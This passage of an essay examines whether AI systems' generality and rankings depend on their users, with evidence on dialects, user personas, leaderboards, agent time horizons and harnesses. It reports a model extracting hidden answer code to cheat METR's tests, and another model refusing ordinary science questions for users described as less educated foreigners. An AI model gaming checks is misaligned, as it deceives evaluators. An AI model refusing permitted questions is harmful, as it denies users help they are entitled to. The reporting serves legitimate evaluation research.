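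More practice isn't always enough, though. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using language models, and those given models averaged 23 prompts a day. On the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful. The models also often gave wrong information on one of the harder tasks, so better prompting might not have helped. Hong and colleagues accept that benchmarks, which often consist of technical questions written by experts, may exaggerate how useful a model is to novices, and that their own trial may underestimate what novices could do with more skill at prompting.

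A fairer test of the model would be to give the users' messages to a good human tutor, who could also reply with questions. If the tutor reached the right answer and the model didn't, the model would lack a skill that the tutor has. If the tutor failed too, the messages would be mainly at fault. We could then divide responsibility between the model and its users for the 43 per cent of failed conversations in which GPT-4o gave no clear answer. The test wouldn't explain the 36 per cent in which the person had the right answer on the screen and chose another. Some of those people may have been careless, but others may have had no way to tell that this answer was better than their own.

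## Whether different populations of users would rank systems differently

Experts may get much better results than beginners and still agree with them about which system is best. If every group of users ranked systems the same way, we could treat a system's generality much as if it were fixed. Weight works like this, since two suitcases both weigh less on the Moon than on Earth, but the same one is heavier in both places.

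### What it takes to change the order

If we leave out tasks, we can divide up the average score that a group of users *u* gets with system *m* in the same way as before:

$$s_{mu} = \mu + a_m + b_u + g_{mu}$$

The last term, $g_{mu}$, is the interaction between system and users, which is how much better or worse this group does with this system than the other terms predict. To compare systems J and K for one group, we subtract one score from the other:

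$$s_{Ju} - s_{Ku} = (a_J - a_K) + (g_{Ju} - g_{Ku})$$

The user effect cancels out when two systems are compared within a group. If J is better on average, a group will do better with K only if the interaction raises K's score relative to J's by more than J's average lead. The result is a rank reversal, in which J scores higher for one group and K scores higher for another. Systems X and Y reversed rank between careful and plain prompts because their average scores were only 0.05 apart, while the interaction shifted the gap by 0.25 in each direction.

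A large interaction between systems and user groups can leave the systems' ranking unchanged. Suppose J scores 99 and K scores 95 with experts, while J scores 90 and K scores 70 with beginners. J is ahead in both groups, but its lead grows from 4 points to 20. Some of that growth may come from the scale, because scores near 100 leave little room for a lead. The scale can't produce a rank reversal in this way, because rescaling that keeps higher scores higher doesn't change which system is ahead.

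The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch made the absence of such interactions a requirement for measurement. He thought that a comparison between two people should not depend on which test items they answered. In his model, a person's odds of getting an item right are her ability divided by the item's difficulty. If Ana has three times Ben's ability, her odds are three times his on every item, so a tester can use any items to compare them. With AI systems in place of the people and users in place of the items, Rasch's requirement is that a comparison between two systems should not depend on who uses them.

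A formula with this property can't reveal a rank reversal because it rules one out. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It ranks AI models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is closely related to Rasch's model and gives each AI model a single strength. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that fitting one formula of this kind to everybody's votes treats differences between users as noise around a ranking they all share.

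Psychologists check for a related property, measurement invariance, before they compare groups of people. A test has it if people with the same ability have the same chance of success whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic question about batting averages may lack it, because children who follow baseball will find it easier than equally numerate children who don't. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, argues that we can't assume invariance between language models either, because developers have fine-tuned them to different degrees on different data.

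Users' prompts can create an equivalent problem. If a dialect makes every model slightly worse, it lowers all their scores without changing their ranking, as a harder exam would. If one model has seen much less of that dialect than its rivals, the dialect puts that model at a particular disadvantage and can change the ranking, like the baseball question.

Most studies of user groups test whether systems score lower for some groups than for others. Lower scores matter to the people in those groups, but they change the ranking only if some systems' scores drop more than others', and they narrow a system's range only if it can no longer do whole kinds of task.

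### The same questions from different people

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models a short description of the person supposedly asking, followed by a multiple-choice question. One description was of a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate, and another was of a man from a Russian village with little schooling and imperfect English. They used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model got right in a version of the experiment that varied only schooling and country.

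| Person described | GPT-4 | Claude Opus (2024) | Llama 3 (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's hardly changed, so GPT-4's lead over Claude grew from under 1 point to 26. The ranking is still the same in every row, because Claude was already behind GPT-4 and stayed just ahead of Llama. On the misconception questions, Claude overtook GPT-4 for two highly educated Chinese users, but by less than a point, which could easily be chance.

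The wording of a description seems to matter as much as the group it describes. Llama got 67 per cent of the science questions right for this highly educated American, but about 90 per cent for two others, whose descriptions the researchers had adapted from real students' web pages, so one description is a poor sample of a group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the descriptions they generated with a language model may caricature people and exaggerate the results.

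The experiment also produced rare evidence that a system's range can be narrower for some users than for others. Claude refused to answer almost 11 per cent of the questions for less educated foreign users, compared with under 4 per cent when it was given no description of the user. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it refused questions about nuclear power, anatomy, women's health and other topics, and in some cases it had answered the same question correctly for everyone else. Users could avoid this by not saying who they are, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that some products now remember personal details from earlier conversations. The ranking by refusals was the same for every type of user, with GPT-4 refusing least and Claude most.

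Researchers have also rewritten test questions in different dialects of English. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), accuracy fell most in Singaporean English and African American English. On questions that a model had answered correctly in standard American English, its accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on a set of yes-or-no reading questions and by 7 to 20 points on the MMLU benchmark. These figures probably overstate the effect of dialect, because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses that any rewording might have changed.

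In the same study, GPT-4o-mini had the smallest drop of any model on the reading questions, while a small Mistral model had the smallest drop on the science questions. This suggests that the effect of a dialect depends on the combination of model and task, but differences in the size of the drop aren't enough to show that any two models changed rank.

Other studies also mostly found lower scores for questions in dialect. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports average drops of 15.5 per cent in social science and 18.2 per cent in the humanities when questions were in African American English. *EnDive* (2025), which tested five models on 12 benchmarks, found much smaller drops for a stronger model. GPT-4o's accuracy on the yes-or-no reading questions fell from 91.75 per cent to 88.33 per cent when they were in African American English. GPT-4o-mini did better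 on school arithmetic in Indian English (92.07 per cent) than in standard American English (88.94 per cent).

*Lost in the Request* (2026), a more recent study, tested email agents, which are AI systems that search a person's messages and act on her requests. Writing the requests in dialect lowered the results on all three benchmarks. The researchers ran all three models on two of the agent systems, and on both, the model with the best baseline result was also the one most often affected by changes in wording. This pattern works against the leading model, so it can reverse the ranking if the gap between models is small enough. But the researchers deliberately tested a worst case by putting as many dialect features as possible in each request, so real users would probably see smaller drops.

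All of these studies altered the text of a test instead of recruiting speakers of the dialect. By contrast, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria use an AI agent for customer-service tasks from a shopping benchmark. Speakers of African American English succeeded less often than speakers of standard American English, and the gap was wider among older people. This is good evidence that a group can complete fewer tasks with an agent, not just like its answers less, but it doesn't show that the group would rank systems differently.

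Having a language model play the users wouldn't be a safe way to find out whether groups rank systems differently, though it would be much cheaper than using real people. Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulated users were also least like real ones for speakers of African American English and Indian English, who are among the people such a study would most need to represent.

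### Other languages

Translating a test into another language hardly changes how models rank on it, even though languages differ more than dialects and so should be more likely to change the order. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared rankings of models on translations of MMLU using Kendall's $\tau_b$, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. The agreement between languages was 0.91 to 0.94, which means that, if there are no ties, about 3 to 5 per cent of pairs of models changed places.

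A translated test has the same questions in every language, but people in different countries want to know different things. The researchers therefore also compared the translations with tests written in the local language, using 29 models (406 pairs). On three of these local tests, the agreement was between 0.87 and 0.89, so roughly 22 to 26 pairs changed order, and the five best models were the same. Another local test, which seems to have relied on knowledge of Sweden, had an agreement of only 0.51 with the Swedish translation of MMLU, so about 100 pairs changed order.

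The effect was stronger for Basque. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared models' benchmark results with rankings based on votes by people who used them in Basque. The ranking from Basque benchmarks was close to the users' ranking, with a correlation above 0.80. On average, Spanish benchmarks had no correlation with the users' ranking. Some English and Spanish benchmarks were strongly negatively correlated with it, so the models that did best on them tended to do worst with Basque speakers. The researchers attributed this to a trade-off between Basque and the other languages.

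Some abilities seem to carry over between languages better than others. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared benchmark rankings with users' votes in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. Rankings on a test of mathematical word problems had correlations of 0.71 to 0.85 with users' votes in all five languages. This fits the Swedish results, because arithmetic doesn't vary by country the way the names of tax forms do.

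### Leaderboards for different groups

The most direct evidence on whether groups rank models differently comes from studies in which people choose between models and researchers then rank the models separately for each group. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow did this in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) for Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. Each person picked a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then said which was better or called it a tie.

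Their formula for one model's advantage over another has the same form as the condition for a rank reversal:

$$\eta_{ij} = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's baseline skill, and $\Delta u$ is the sum of its adjustments for the voter's age group, ethnicity and politics. The voter prefers the model with the lower baseline if the adjustments favour it by enough. The formula leaves out how good or bad the voter finds AI models in general, since that would be the same for both models. A study of this kind can therefore detect that a group ranks the models differently, but not that it rates them all lower.

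Petrova and colleagues found that rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and first among older people in both countries.

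Many models further down the list had nearly equal scores, so a tiny difference can move one several places. But the statistical method pulls each group's adjustments towards zero unless the votes support them, and the large shifts by age are therefore less likely to be due to chance alone.

Votes on LMArena also differ by language. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, grouped the votes by the language of the prompt and looked for pairs of models that different groups ranked in opposite orders. For the five most disputed pairs, two groups drawn at random disagreed 42 to 47 per cent of the time, usually because English speakers preferred one model and others preferred the other. For instance, a version of Claude Opus 4 was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini was much more popular outside English. A typical pair would show less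 disagreement.

Khalaf and colleagues also define a winner everyone would agree on as a model that does at least as well as every rival in every group. Gemini 2.5 Pro won on the pooled votes but didn't meet this standard, because it did noticeably worse in some languages. A random mixture of four models, including Gemini, gave the worst-served language group a better result than Gemini alone.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had cast at least 25 votes on Chatbot Arena. The average correlation between a person's own ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings, a method from chess, and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry formula. They conclude that the overall ranking fails to reflect most people's preferences.

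It is safer to conclude that each person cast too few votes. The average person submitted 59 prompts, and there were 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six of her comparisons. A model she preferred 60 per cent of the time would have about a 46 per cent chance of winning no more than three of those six. Her ranking would therefore match the overall one poorly even if everyone had identical tastes. The two methods used the same votes but gave very different results, which also suggests noise.

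More data of the same kind won't easily solve this. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* notes that one Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three votes per user. Rankings for large groups, such as everyone over 55, are much more reliable than rankings for individual users.

### Preferring an answer and getting the job done

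These votes record which answer people preferred, and people can prefer one answer even when both do the task. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar voting site run by the French government, and says that its leaderboard is meant to reflect users' relative preferences, not performance on particular tasks. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from the data-labelling company Scale AI, describes a leaderboard designed to rank models separately by users' country, education, age and language. It found that voters strongly favoured certain response lengths and kinds of formatting, so two of those rankings may differ because one group likes a format, such as bullet points, more than the other does.

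In the Prolific study, a language model judged that 92.6 per cent of the conversations had achieved their purpose. If that is roughly right, most votes were between two answers that were both good enough. Participants also voted separately on different qualities, and Magistral came second for how smoothly it conversed but seventh for how well it did the task. Younger people may therefore have liked it more for how it conversed than for how well it did their tasks.

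Differences in taste can change which of two systems users rank higher without changing the range of tasks either system can do for them. If two models can both write a florist's letters, plan her deliveries and sort out her tax records, they cover the same tasks for her, whichever she prefers using. Taste does change a system's range for a user when it affects whether an answer is useful to them at all. Someone who gives up on long replies may get nothing from a model that always writes them. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to ask whether each answer was good enough, as well as which was better.

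The evidence that rankings change with the task is stronger. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) used up to 1.5 million Arena votes to train a model to predict how 130 other models would rank on a given prompt. It predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would do much better than GPT-4o on arithmetic and much worse on a suspenseful horror story. The researchers then built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted rank. On Chatbot Arena, the router scored 25 points more than the best single model, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 54 per cent of the votes between them.

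That result is about preferences too, but Frick and colleagues also tried the router on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with answers that a computer can check. The router scored higher than any of the models it could choose from. This is only possible if different models are best at different questions, so the changes in ranking aren't just a matter of taste.

Which model does best depends on the task, and this would be true even if everyone worded their prompts in the same way. Different populations would still rank the models differently, because accountants, for example, need more arithmetic than novelists do. People who think generality belongs to the system can easily accept this, since the two groups are only giving different weights to the same fixed strengths. They have a harder time explaining why a user described as Iranian got worse answers to the same science questions, although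 they can say that the description was part of the prompt.

### Close rivals and distant ones

Rank reversals may occur mostly between models that are nearly equal. The gap between an old model and a new one may be so large that no ordinary difference between users could reverse their order. In Chang and colleagues' trial, GPT-4o's lead over the weaker Llama model shrank when people used the models, but it didn't disappear.

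*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses a dataset in which ordinary online workers and subject experts judged the same pairs of answers from six models. On the pairs where each group was unanimous, the workers and the experts chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order, because most of their disagreements cancelled out in the averages.

Switching from one group of judges to the other still changed the models' win rates, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. Two models change places only if the difference between their changes is greater than the gap between them, and that difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two of the six models were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38 per cent chance of changing places, though they did not. On the same assumptions, the chance is about 5 per cent for a gap of 4.3 points and less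 than one in ten thousand for a gap of 10 points.

Jha calculated that if a leaderboard had more models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the gaps between them would be smaller, and the ranking would be much less likely to stay the same if the judges changed.

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
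| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

These figures come from shifts in only six models and assume that the shifts are independent of each other. The judges rated answers to prompts other people had written, so their disagreements don't include any effect of how people write prompts. Two groups that differ more, such as English and Basque speakers, would produce larger shifts and could reverse larger gaps.

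The calculation supports the idea that models far apart in capability keep their order, but it is little help to someone choosing between the latest ones. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead since then lasted a little over three months. If the leading models keep overtaking one another, they are probably close enough for the best choice to depend on who will use them.

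Even a large average gap between two models doesn't guarantee that every group of users would rank them the same way. A new model's lead over an old one on English tests may be much smaller in Basque, or may not exist at all if the old model had more training in Basque. The range of tasks a model helps with can also depend on who is using it. If a new model refuses to discuss anatomy with anyone who mentions a village school, an older model that answers could cover more of what a rural health worker needs, even if it is far behind on average.

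## Whether systems that act on their own still need a user population

Schellaert and colleagues defined human-centred generality for models that respond to prompts, which they contrasted with systems that work on their own. The contrast was clear in 2023, when a chatbot normally did nothing between messages. People now also use agents, which are language models that can use tools and take many steps before they reply, and an agent can do hours of work from one short instruction. If the florist can type "sort out Saturday's deliveries" and leave the rest to an agent, how well she writes prompts may no longer matter.

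The florist's results could still depend on her in other ways. User populations differ in how they ask, what tasks they bring and what they count as useful, and each of these can affect a score separately. Her results depend on her skill if she gets more from the system by wording requests well, giving it the right information or catching its mistakes. They depend on her choice of tasks if the system is better at planning delivery routes than at handling tax records. They depend on her standard of success if she accepts any route that gets the flowers there by noon, while another florist would accept only the shortest.

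Autonomy can reduce the dependence on skill. It can't remove the dependence on tasks and standards, because someone still has to want something done and decide whether the result is good enough. If wording makes no difference to how well an agent does for a user *h*, the 2023 formula reduces to

$$V_h(M) = \sum_t P(t \mid h)\; v_h(M,t)$$

Both factors still depend on the user, because she needs the task done and the result is worth something to her. Some of her skill still matters too, because $v_h$ subtracts the effort of checking the work, and a florist can probably check a delivery plan faster than her accountant could.

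### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how much agents can do by themselves is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the difficulty of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and has each agent try every task six times. It then fits a curve to the agent's results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the agent's chance of success is roughly

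$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here *H* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time, and $\beta$ determines how steeply the curve falls. With a horizon of 16 hours and a $\beta$ of 1, an agent would succeed at 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks. The agent usually works several times faster than a person, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean it runs for 16 hours.

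In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

These figures measure capability, meaning how difficult a task a model can complete. They are little evidence of generality, because most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model could therefore do two days' programming and still be unreliable at ten-minute jobs in a flower shop.

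A long horizon is also only weak evidence that users need less skill. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can check the results. Before the main test, METR's staff choose a suitable harness for each model and fix faults in how it runs, so experts have already done some elicitation. So the horizon measures how much work a model can do once someone has described the job properly. The beginner with the bakery has trouble earlier, because he doesn't know what to ask for.

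The measure also depends on a norm group. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, included people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones when estimating how long a task takes. This raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress seems to depend much less than the horizons do on how METR treats its human results.

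### What agents can work out for themselves

Tests that give a model no instructions provide better evidence on skill. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model solved almost all of the games in one set-up. As it played, the model also wrote its own notes in a private shorthand, recording where things were, how they interacted and what to do next. With a chatbot, the user has to supply much of this information between prompts.

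Agents can also delegate. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI researchers' agents starting other agents, so some of the instructions no longer come from a person. OpenAI also claims that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better at understanding what users intend, though the company has an interest in saying so.

The games show that a model can work out a goal that nobody has told it about, but each game has a definite goal set by its designer. ARC Prize itself notes that the benchmark doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The florist may not have decided whether a wedding order comes before a hospital order if the van is late. If she hasn't, an agent can't learn her preference by studying her emails. A good question from the agent would spare her from having to foresee the problem when she wrote her instruction, but she would still have to decide the answer.

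### People who keep stepping in

OpenAI's staff give their agents a lot of help. The company's September report looked at successful tasks from the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours, and over half involved at least one human intervention. The figure doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without help, since a researcher may step in to save time or because she has changed her mind. But OpenAI also says its agents still require significant steering, especially on complex tasks. Its researchers are among the most experienced users, so the florist would probably find it harder to know when to step in.

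OpenAI's researchers also set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Human researchers seem to play a similar role at Anthropic. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation from November 2026, which found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the benefit came from using models as research assistants. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

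Agents are becoming more successful at the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), reporting on the company's November update, says that the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate.

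That warning matters because the agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. Without help, they completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25 per cent of assignments to write code for inference systems, which run a finished model. If a team delegates equal numbers of each, its average success rate is 52 per cent. If it learns from experience and makes monitoring 80 per cent of what it delegates, the average rises to 68 per cent, even though the agents are no better at either job.

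A model's reliability can vary widely even among tasks of the same length and general kind. On METR tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. One engineer could therefore find it completely reliable and another find it useless, depending on which of these tasks their work resembled. Better prompting might help the second engineer, although METR had already given the model a full description of each task.

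Ordinary users' skill still made some difference in early 2026. Anthropic found that its longer-standing users had more successful conversations, even after it controlled for the kind of task. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that these users were 8.7 percentage points less likely to give Claude an instruction without following up, and far more likely to refine the work over several messages. If experience mainly taught people to write one perfect instruction, we would expect the opposite. But longer-standing users also brought more complex requests, which may need more messages regardless of the user's experience. The data also come from a single week in February, before the latest agents, so the advantage of experience may have shrunk since.

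### One model in two harnesses

An agent needs a harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and attempts, and the choice of harness can affect its results more than most differences between users do. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

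| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model's best scores on the same games were 62.7 per cent, at maximum effort, and 99.9 per cent, at high effort. At matching effort levels, the gap ranges from about 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort.

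The table also shows that a harness can make the score depend less on the user's skill. With the Standard harness, the choice of effort level changed the score by up to 45 points, so users would benefit from knowing which level to pick. With the other harness, every level scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, so someone who had never heard of the setting would lose at most 3.2 points.

OpenAI's engineers supplied the skill that went into that harness, and other people have to know that the harness exists. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but Sol completed all six once OpenAI switched on the two settings. A software developer who builds a product on the model without those settings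 might conclude that it can't play such games, and her customers couldn't correct the mistake by prompting.

People who think generality belongs to the system can accept this, provided they say which system they mean. A model in one harness and the same model in another are two different systems, each with its own range, so "How general is GPT-6 Astra?" has no answer until someone names the harness. This is easy to forget. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7. Astra was still far ahead, but much of the apparent gap came from the change of harness.

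ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they have different uses. The Standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions. A score from the harness that comes with a product is more useful to a customer who would buy that product.

### What counts as success

When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the result depended mainly on how cheating was scored. The model exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods more often than any other public model METR had tested in its usual harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts these attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

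On the conditional account of ability, a model can do a task if its attempts at it reliably succeed. This seems to favour discarding runs in which the model cheated, because a model that steals an answer hasn't attempted the task the tester had in mind and so hasn't shown that it would fail at it. But discarding those runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The plausible range for the 71-hour estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours.

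Counting cheating as failure is sensible because a customer can't use work that only fools the automatic checker. That standard comes from what people want software for, and it can't be determined from the model's weights. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even a test of autonomous work may depend partly on how someone writes the request.

Most users would agree about stolen answers, but they disagree about much else. Suppose an agent plans next week's shifts at two bakeries by copying last week's. One owner is delighted because the shifts are covered. The other rejects the plan because two of her staff have asked for different days. The agent did the same work for both owners, but its range includes shift planning only for the first.

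A leading model can still be inadequate for users with demanding standards. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that six models tried some of the organisation's own work and none met the standard it expects of employees, although two of them were at the top of its capabilities index. METR had a similar experience with the longer, more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

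These failures would be evidence that generality depends on the user only if some other employer would have accepted the work. If no employer would have, the models can't do the work yet. Neither result shows which is the case, but a tester could find out by showing the same work to several organisations.

Differences in tasks and standards may also help explain why agents do so much worse in real jobs than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that agents reach 80 per cent reliability on real tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on benchmarks, at the same reliability, are 33 and 41 times longer. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four. The researchers'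 prompting probably doesn't explain all of the rest, because Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

### If a system chose its own tasks

An agent might one day decide for itself what to work on. OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that they described developing some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One researcher had no confidence that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas for much longer.

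A system's own choices would be a poor basis for measuring its generality, though, because it could succeed at everything it tries by attempting very little. An agent that attempts only sudoku puzzles, and solves them all, has a perfect record. To call it narrow, we have to compare what it does with a list of tasks it didn't choose. That list doesn't have to come from the system's users. Hendrycks and colleagues took theirs from a theory of human abilities, and a tester could apply it to an agent that nobody uses.

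Most autonomous systems will have people who depend on their work, even if nobody prompts the systems. If an agent ran a parcel service without staff, its customers would still decide where the parcels go, and they would disagree about whether a parcel left in the rain counts as delivered.
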